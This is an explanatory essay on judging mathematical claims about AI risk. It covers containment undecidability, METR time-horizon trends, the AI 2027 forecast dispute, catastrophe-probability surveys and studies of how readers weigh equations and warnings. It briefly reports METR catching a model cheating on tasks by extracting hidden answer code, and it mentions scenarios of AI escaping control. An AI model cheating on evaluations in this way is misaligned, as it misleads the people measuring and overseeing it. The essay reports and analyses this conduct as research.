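The proof assumes that the checker must answer correctly about every program in a finite time and may never reply "don't know". Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it act when it wouldn't. The theorem does not rule out a cautious gatekeeper who blocks every program that lacks a proof of harmlessness, which would stop all harmful programs and some harmless ones too.

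The theorem also doesn't rule out checking particular programs. Anyone can see that a program which prints the date and stops will not open a dam. Alfonseca and colleagues give a harder example, busy beavers, though not to make this point. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before stopping, and no general method can identify them all. In 2016 there were still about 40 programs of one size (five states) that nobody could prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration identified the busy beaver of that size by working through the cases, which is consistent with the theorem, and a computer checked the proof.

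Engineers already prove things about restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, since otherwise it would be no use against epidemics or poverty. This premise connects their theorem to superintelligence, but it doesn't quite support their conclusion. People need not let a machine run every program it is able to run, and they might be able to prove something about the particular machine they have built.

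Proving that text from today's neural networks will do no harm is hard mainly because the networks are enormous and nobody has a precise definition of harm. The halting problem is a smaller obstacle, because a network does a fixed number of calculations for each fragment of text and so always finishes it. It matters more when a system writes and runs its own programs.

The proof also doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent, so it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They think it is unclear whether people could reasonably be as confident about using a superintelligence, and they admit that computability theory can't answer the question. They also cite Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to suggest that people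 may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes this use of Rice's theorem and finds that deciding whether a machine is intelligent or contained is not necessarily impossible. A non-specialist can't judge this part of the dispute because it is about the mathematics itself.

Little of this reached the newspapers. When a journal published the paper in 2021, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where some of the researchers worked, announced that people would be unable to control superintelligent machines, and news sites reported that calculations had shown it. The paper's title can easily be read the same way. But these accounts turned a proof that no method works for every possible program into a claim that no method will work for superintelligent machines. That doesn't follow, just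 as the fact that no key opens every lock doesn't mean that nobody can open the front door.

The theorem rules out one kind of assurance. No tool can correctly classify every possible AI program as safe or unsafe and always reach an answer, so a company that claimed to offer one would be wrong.

### What to ask about a theorem

A person who can't follow a proof can still ask what it assumes. Papers often state their assumptions in ordinary English, in the introduction or the closing discussion, because mathematicians need to know them too. Turner and colleagues put their warning about optimal policies in their conclusion, and Alfonseca and colleagues state one of their assumptions in its own numbered paragraph. If a news report or a company's announcement leaves out the assumptions, the reader can look for them in the paper or ask somebody who has read it.

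Readers can then ask who says that real systems meet the theorem's assumptions, and on what evidence. For example, a developer might announce a mathematical proof that its AI system will never send a customer's data to anyone else. The proof may cover only a simplified model of the system, or only the software that surrounds it, and it may assume that staff have set the permissions correctly. Somebody should be able to say who checked that the assumptions hold. If the only answer is that the proof is correct, nobody has given evidence that it applies to the real system.

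Getting an answer is easier than judging it. A non-specialist can learn that the power-seeking theorem assumes optimal policies, but probably couldn't tell how much changes when Turner and Tadepalli drop that assumption. Some assumptions are hard to notice. The shutdown result depends on how one divides the world into states, and it took a philosopher who could read the mathematics to come up with Dreamland. When the evidence for a bridge premise comes from experiments on trained systems, judging it takes some knowledge of machine learning, which a mathematician may also lack.

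## Reading trend lines, forecasts and probabilities of catastrophe

Many people have seen the chart published by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It plots each system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans need. METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and forecasters now use them to argue that AI will soon do months of work unaided.

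### How METR gets its number

METR starts with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying the times rather than adding them. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, because 1 × 4 = 2 × 2.

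METR then runs the AI system on each task six times and records how often it succeeds. Systems usually manage the tasks that take people a few seconds and often fail at those that take a day. METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results, which gives an estimated chance of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

When METR first tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, its 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) also gave the 80% horizon, which was 25 minutes. Somebody who needs GPT-5 to succeed four times out of five therefore has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve relating success rate to task length is fitted to the logarithm of task length, so these two points determine the rest of it. The curve gives GPT-5 about a 20%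 chance at a task of twelve and a half hours, and a 99% chance only at tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more short tasks.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% figures may come from the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that the fit is very sensitive to how systems do on the easiest tasks, and that this sensitivity tends to make the curve too shallow. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If GPT-5's figures changed by those maximum amounts, its 50% horizon would be about 89 minutes and its 80% horizon about 50 minutes.

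### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon means that a system succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't measure how long the system works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The success rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so trying again would help only with the rest.

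The people whom METR times also come to each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who already knows the project could be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen, and put one leading model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how people took the original study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. The study provided little evidence about that, because it tested neat, self-contained tasks. Applying the chart to ordinary jobs, like applying a theorem to the real world, requires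 a premise that connects the two.

### Doubling times

The original study found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more tasks. They include three doubling times for the same measure, which differ because METR fitted the trend over different periods. The table below applies each rate to a system with a 60-minute horizon.

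| Period fitted | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 hours | 48 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours | 295 hours |

Dividing 365 by the doubling time in days gives the number of doublings in a year, and the 60-minute horizon doubles that many times. A doubling time of 89 days gives 4.1 doublings, so the horizon grows about 17-fold. A doubling time of 196 days gives fewer than two. After two years, the horizon at the fast rate is 22 times as long as at the slow one, so much of the forecast depends on which period the forecaster chooses to fit.

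Two of METR's estimates provide a rough check on these rates. METR's January table gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. That is nearer to the fast rate, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to determine the limit of its abilities.

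The same model led the forecaster Ajeya Cotra to revise a prediction. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she thought this much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

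Errors in these guesses affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If every human time in the collection were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. A rise from one hour to two would become a rise from two hours to four, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found this pattern. One kind of systematic error in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and this could change the doubling time. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, so the reanalysis would also benefit from being checked.

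### One model, three horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

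The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases, but changing the scoring rule changes the result by a factor of more than 20. Each rule has some merit. A customer who wants working software gains nothing when the model cheats, so counting those attempts as failures seems right. But a system that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this rule may understate its abilities. Leaving those attempts out removes several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval for the 71 hours runs from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR called none of the three figures a robust measurement. Someone could accurately quote the first figure to reassure people or the last to alarm them.

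### Neat tasks and real work

METR has since added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times are again estimates. The year's longest horizon therefore seems to have reached the top of Cotra's January range weeks before the year ended, though on a different set of tasks.

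The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a system on millions of attempts at a task when a program can mark them, but no such program exists for philosophy.

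The companies' own records provide another test of the bridge premise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used such figures to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

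Naam has a good case that the chart overstates what AI can reliably do at work, but by how much depends on the success rate he chose. At a success rate of about 50%, OpenAI's figure is two to four hours and METR's is a working week, a difference of 10 to 20 times. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, and if they hand over harder ones as the systems improve, as they may, that would hide some of the progress. The success rate also doubled in seven months, which does not suggest that progress has stalled.

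### Why exponential growth is hard to picture

People underestimate exponential growth even when they can see all the numbers, an error psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate exponential growth from figures and graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growth. People seem to add where they should multiply. After seeing a horizon go from one hour to two to four, they expect six or seven next instead of eight, and the error gets bigger with every step.

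METR's chart avoids this problem by using a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the side multiplies the value by the same amount. One minute is as far from ten minutes as one hour is from ten hours, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. But many readers misunderstand such scales. During the pandemic, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans the same Covid death figures on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale and asked a simple question about the graph. About 84% answered correctly with the ordinary scale and 41% with the logarithmic one. Specialists also had trouble in a study by Duncan Menge and colleagues, published in 2018, which tested members of the Ecological Society of America. It found that 93% read graphs correctly with ordinary axes, but only 56% did when both axes were logarithmic.

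A logarithmic scale also makes uncertainty look smaller. The interval for Opus 4.6 looks like a modest bar on METR's chart, although its upper end is 13 times its lower end. A non-specialist can see what the line means by redrawing a few points on ordinary graph paper or writing the hours in a column.

This research shows that people underestimate where exponential growth will lead if it continues, but none of it shows that AI will keep improving exponentially. Somebody who has learned about this bias can easily make the opposite mistake of treating any doubt about the trend as a failure to understand exponentials.

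### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story of how AI might take over its own development and then escape control. An accompanying forecasting model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other started from the date when AI would master a set of research tasks and added time for it to gain the abilities it still lacked.

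In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. He mainly criticized its option for superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.4 months, the third about 4.9, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years, at which point the time horizon is infinite.

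The forecast depends heavily on the shape of this curve, and less than it should on the data. With a first doubling of six months, a system with a horizon of 15 minutes would need about 45 months to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. A system sixty times weaker, with a horizon of 15 seconds, would need about 52 months. That puts the weaker system only seven months behind, when under ordinary exponential growth it would be almost three years behind. titotal argued that neither theory nor the record of past systems gave good reason to adopt such a curve. He also found that parts of the computer code did not match the published description, and that a graph the group had circulated did not show what the model calculated.

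Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, accepted several of these points and the group corrected the model, but he defended the superexponential option. He argued that if AI ever becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite by definition, so at some point the growth must be faster than exponential. The step from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may also be smaller than the step from one-week tasks to two-week tasks, because a system that can plan a year's work has few new skills to learn. Lifland added that the group's forecasts rested partly on judgement as well as on the model. titotal replied to that sort of defence that people were basing decisions about their lives on a model that didn't justify such reliance.

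Lifland's argument makes some speeding up plausible, but it doesn't establish when the speedup starts or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. The model can't produce a date without those details.

A person without advanced mathematics could follow most of this dispute once titotal had written it down. Anyone can ask why growth should speed up, whether the published picture came from the model, and whether the answer would change if today's systems were much weaker. But somebody had to read the code and run it to discover that the answer would hardly change. Judging the corrected model is harder still, because its result depends on many estimated quantities that interact.

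In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the superexponential curve predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, when GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. The commenter couldn't see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would arrive in time. No such model arrived by then, but on Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The curve was off by a few months, much less than its critics would have predicted, though one point can't show that its shape is right.

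In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a new one that put full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI along the way. When the group graded its scenario early in 2026, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, two years of the scenario would take about three. But by November 2026 Kokotajlo had returned to an earlier date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027 "after all".

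The most influential new evidence was a METR report that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic had removed the most important data from the published version as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the estimate, however much mathematics they know. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi says he also thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, but warns that some people are treating it as the expected course of events. He adds that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the date dramatically. That is a reason to give little weight to any particular year, including a comfortably distant one.

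### What researchers say when asked for a probability

The best-known estimates of the probability of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe loss, come from AI Impacts. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. It put three versions of the question to them:

- What is the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species? The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
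- What is the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes such an outcome? The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.
- What is the probability that future AI advances cause such an outcome within the next 100 years? The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean far above it. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. Headlines can therefore give the chance as one in six or one in twenty based on the same replies. Neither figure describes a typical researcher well, because the answers are so spread out.

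The second result is also inconsistent with the first. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and a part can't be more probable than the whole. The second median should therefore be no higher than the first, but it is twice as high. Readers can notice this without knowing any machine learning. Mentioning loss of control probably made a particular story easier to imagine.

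Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers did not have settled views about the future.

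### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike without similar cases, using physics and observations of the sky. Nobody has a record of cases similar to human extinction by AI, or a theory of it comparable to orbital mechanics. Estimates of that risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating them as numbers makes them look more reliable than they are.

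Even when forecasters have good records on elections or wars, their skill at forecasting very unlikely events is hard to establish. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening this year, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If no disaster happens, the second looks better. But even if the first is exactly right, there is a 37% chance of a year with no disasters. It could take many years to find out which of them to trust, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction.

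Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. A government that allows a company to train a more powerful system has in effect decided that the danger is small enough, whether or not anybody wrote down a percentage. In 2024 Scott Alexander defended this kind of probability as simply a clear way to say how likely someone thinks something is. Words are less clear than numbers. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months either a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown. One listener may take that to mean 5% and another 40%, and they would want quite different things done about it.

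The two sides disagree less than it seems. Alexander is right that stating a number makes a person's belief clearer and can expose a muddle, as the question about loss of control did. But a clear belief can still be poorly founded, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. That objection applies equally to a confident estimate of one in a million, which has no record of similar cases to support it either. Some decisions don't depend on the dispute. Requiring companies to report serious accidents is a small burden and would be sensible whether the probability of catastrophe is 5% or 0.1%, but halting AI development for ten years would be very hard to justify without some view about which figure is nearer the truth.

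## How missing mathematics affects judgement

People who can't check the mathematics behind a claim can make two opposite errors. They may trust the claim more because it contains mathematics, or they may read a simplified version, find it easy to follow, and become too sure that they can judge the claim. Psychologists have studied both errors, mostly on topics other than AI. Both are separate from misreading exponential growth.

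### Impressed by equations

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and came to suspect that people in his new field were too impressed by equations. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 Americans who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. He recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 50 cents each.

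Every participant read the abstracts, or short summaries, of two published papers, one on how islanders in the Torres Strait share the food they catch and the other on how a criminal record affects someone's chances of getting a job. Eriksson added a sentence adapted from a paper on reaction times to one of the abstracts. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. Half the participants saw the sentence in the first abstract and half in the second, so any real difference in quality between the papers would cancel out.

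Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. On average, the abstract with the meaningless equation scored 4.7 points higher than the one without it, but the gain depended on what participants had studied.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
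| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the gains in the last two rows are statistically reliable. The experiment included only 16 medical graduates, too few to tell whether equations impress them. The equation swayed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as it swayed those who had read 10 to 100.

The effect is modest. The difference between each participant's two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points, so many participants must have preferred the abstract without the equation. Eriksson also didn't test an extra sentence without mathematics, so some of the gain may have come from the statement that the researchers had developed a model. He acknowledges that science graduates may differ from the others in more than mathematical training. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, although the result is often cited.

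There is more evidence about irrelevant neuroscience. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings, some good and some bad ones that only restated the finding. Some explanations also included an irrelevant remark about brain scans. The remark raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and among 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, but not among 48 experts. Taking the course didn't prevent this, although 22 students is a very small group.

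*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar online experiment with 430 people, which again found that the irrelevant neuroscience mostly swayed those with less expertise. It also cites an analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. The results were less clear-cut in the paper's own classroom experiment, where 887 biology and biochemistry students, over many years, each rated one explanation of the same finding and preferred the good explanation without the brain scans.

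Not everything that looks scientific has this effect. A 2014 study reported that people had more faith in a drug when its description came with a simple bar chart, even though the chart added no information. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen repeated the chart experiments four times with 623 people in all and found the chart no more persuasive than the text alone. If anything, it slightly helped people understand the numbers. They did not repeat a third experiment, in which a chemical formula had seemed to make the drug more convincing, so their results provide little evidence about formulas.

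Specialists in AI may also give equations too much credit. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt write that more equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when the equations are hard to decipher. Early in Lipton's doctorate, a more experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations. Steinhardt admits that one of his own papers discussed some mathematics that had limited relevance to its proposed method. Lipton and Steinhardt use the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they relate. A theorem can then make a weak verbal argument next to it look stronger. The evidence here is the testimony of two insiders rather than an experiment, but the reviewers they describe have far more mathematical training than most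 of Eriksson's participants.

### Too sure after an easy account

The easiness effect is the tendency to trust one's own judgement more after reading a simplified account. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues tested it in *When science becomes too easy* (2017) by giving laypeople real articles about medical research, some written for the general public and some for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them.

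Critics objected that the sample was small, but earlier and later experiments had similar results. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) lists ten that found at least part of the effect, in subjects from climate policy to educational research. Scharrer led six of the ten, so they provide less independent support than ten experiments led by different researchers would.

Researchers have two explanations for the effect. One is that people who understand a simple account conclude that the subject is simple too, and so overrate their ability to judge it. The other is that text that is easy to read feels familiar, and people tend to mistake familiarity for truth. Either could affect a reader of a popular book about AI. Someone who understands the sentence "an AI system that pursues a goal will resist being switched off" may not notice that whether it is true depends on what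 training produces.

The 2025 study tested the effect on 179 students in German-language degree courses, none of them studying psychology. They watched four cartoons about psychological research, each about two minutes long. About half the students heard summaries in plain language, and the rest heard the original scientific abstracts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the plain versions scored 5.16 for trustworthiness, against 4.56 for the scientific ones. Students who heard the plain versions also felt better able to judge whether a study was true (3.52 against 3.11). The two groups did not differ reliably in whether they felt able to make a decision without reading more or asking an expert.

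Before the cartoons, some of the students watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it. The video made no measurable difference. Earlier attempts had worked a little better. When experimenters warned readers that independent fact-checkers disputed a text, they became more sceptical and more inclined to consult an expert, but still found the easy texts more persuasive than the difficult ones.

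It is harder to show that the extra confidence is a mistake. The plain cartoons were easier to understand, and someone who understands a study better can reasonably feel somewhat more able to judge it. The experiment recorded how able the students felt to judge the studies, but didn't test how well they could judge them. Even with the plain versions, their average confidence was below the middle of the scale, which doesn't suggest that they thought they were experts.

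Difficult writing can also make a claim seem more credible. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* describes a 2011 study in which laypeople found texts more credible when they included references and details of method. A 2023 experiment compared such scientific features with easy language, and only the scientific features raised credibility. Results on how readers judge the scientists themselves are also mixed. In one experiment reported in *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), simpler summaries made scientists seem less intelligent but more credible and trustworthy. When the researchers used twenty pairs of texts instead of five, simpler summaries still made scientists seem less intelligent, but the effect on credibility was only marginally significant and the effect on trustworthiness was not significant.

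Jargon also affects how readers see themselves. Hillary Shulman and colleagues, in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), had about 650 adults read paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Those who got versions full of technical terms found them harder to read, felt less knowledgeable about science and took less interest in it. Defining the terms didn't help.

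Shulman's and Scharrer's experiments both compare an easy text with a difficult one, and in both the easy text leaves readers more confident. People usually cite Shulman's to show that jargon makes readers underrate themselves, and Scharrer's to show that plain language makes them overrate themselves. Neither comparison can show which group has the right amount of confidence, because that would require testing how well the readers can judge the claims.

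A study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 comes closer, because it measured what people knew. Simone Lackner and colleagues used four large surveys from Europe and the United States, spanning 30 years, that tested people on scientific facts and let them answer "don't know". The researchers treated a wrong answer as a sign of overconfidence, since the person could have admitted not knowing. Suppose two people each get six of twelve questions right, but one answers "don't know" to the other six and the other gets them all wrong. By this measure, the second person is more overconfident.

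By this measure, overconfidence was greatest among people with an intermediate amount of knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes to science. That should worry anyone who has read a few books about AI and feels confident about the subject. However, the surveys found only a correlation, so they can't show that learning a little makes a person overconfident. They also tested knowledge of school-style facts, and someone who guesses at a quiz question may be more careful about a claim that matters.

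### How audiences respond to warnings about AI

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

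In the surveys, participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability of catastrophe if AI companies go ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the share who felt very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard or read only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their average rose by about 12 percentage points, compared with three points among the 32 people who had heard a great deal. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but the group is too small to show a trend.

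These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and an hour of unfamiliar arguments may have led some people to rate their earlier knowledge lower than they would have at the start. Although the polling was anonymous, some may have given higher estimates because they felt they were expected to.

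It is reasonable for a newcomer who hears a new argument for danger to raise their estimate if the argument has any merit. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because an hour with one advocate, even under questioning, leaves out a great deal. But the study had no comparison group, such as an audience for an equally able speaker who thought the danger was small, so we can't tell whether newcomers are more open to warnings than to reassurance.

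Another experiment tested whether wording matters apart from content. Critics often complain that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make AI systems seem more human and more capable than they are. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American adults seven or eight pages of fairly neutral articles about either chatbots and similar systems or the software that recommends films and products. The articles came in two versions. One said, for example, that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Another group read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and serious harms to society.

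After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, Hou and colleagues had 815 participants, including 97 in the Doomsday group. Before and after the reading, they asked everyone who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it and how much safety testing can achieve, among other things. When they combined the results for the two kinds of software, the human-sounding words made little or no difference on nearly every question. The result was unclear for the question of whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The experiment covered a single sitting, so it can't rule out an effect from years of reading such language.

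The Doomsday packet made readers less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI systems safe. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the packet had an effect than if it had none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, although one might expect such a packet to affect those views most.

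The figure of 37 for safety testing is weaker evidence than it appears. To avoid repeating questions, the researchers asked one set about testing before the reading and another afterwards, always in the same order. Some of the change may therefore come from differences between the two sets. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two wordings, since both groups answered the same questions in the same order. It also doesn't affect the finding about society, for which there was only one question.

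Together, the two studies suggest that spending an hour or less with a strong warning can shift people's opinions of AI, and that the substance of the warning matters more than whether it describes machines as thinking. Nobody in either study had to judge whether an argument was sound, so neither study shows that people judged badly.

### Whether training protects people

Eriksson's science graduates and Weisberg's experts resisted irrelevant material that impressed other people. In 2013, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Dan Kahan and colleagues, reported a famous experiment that seemed to show that skill with numbers can also make people's judgement worse. Motivated numeracy is the use of that skill to reach a conclusion that suits one's politics.

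The experiment used a problem that is easy to get wrong. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a version with invented figures for cities with and without gun control.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Many people notice that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But the first row has more cities, so the right comparison is between the shares in the last column, which participants have to work out themselves. In these figures, crime rose less often in cities with gun control. People can make the same mistake with AI. If reported accidents double while the number of users triples, reported accidents per user fall by a third.

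Kahan and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 1,111 American adults after testing their numeracy. More numerate people did better when the figures were about a skin cream, but when the same figures were about gun control, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the gun control problem right when the answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

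Kahan argues that numerate people use their skill selectively. They go back to the table and work out the shares only if they dislike the obvious answer. Less numerate people are more likely to accept the obvious answer whether they like it or not. If he is right, teaching people more mathematics could deepen a political disagreement. The same might happen with AI if people came to see views about its dangers as a sign of which political side someone is on.

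Later attempts to find this pattern have mostly failed. Ballarini and Sloman reported one such failure, but *Key Insight* (2017), published by Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication, since they had been testing a way to reduce bias. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* mentions another unsuccessful replication, which was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their plan before collecting the data.

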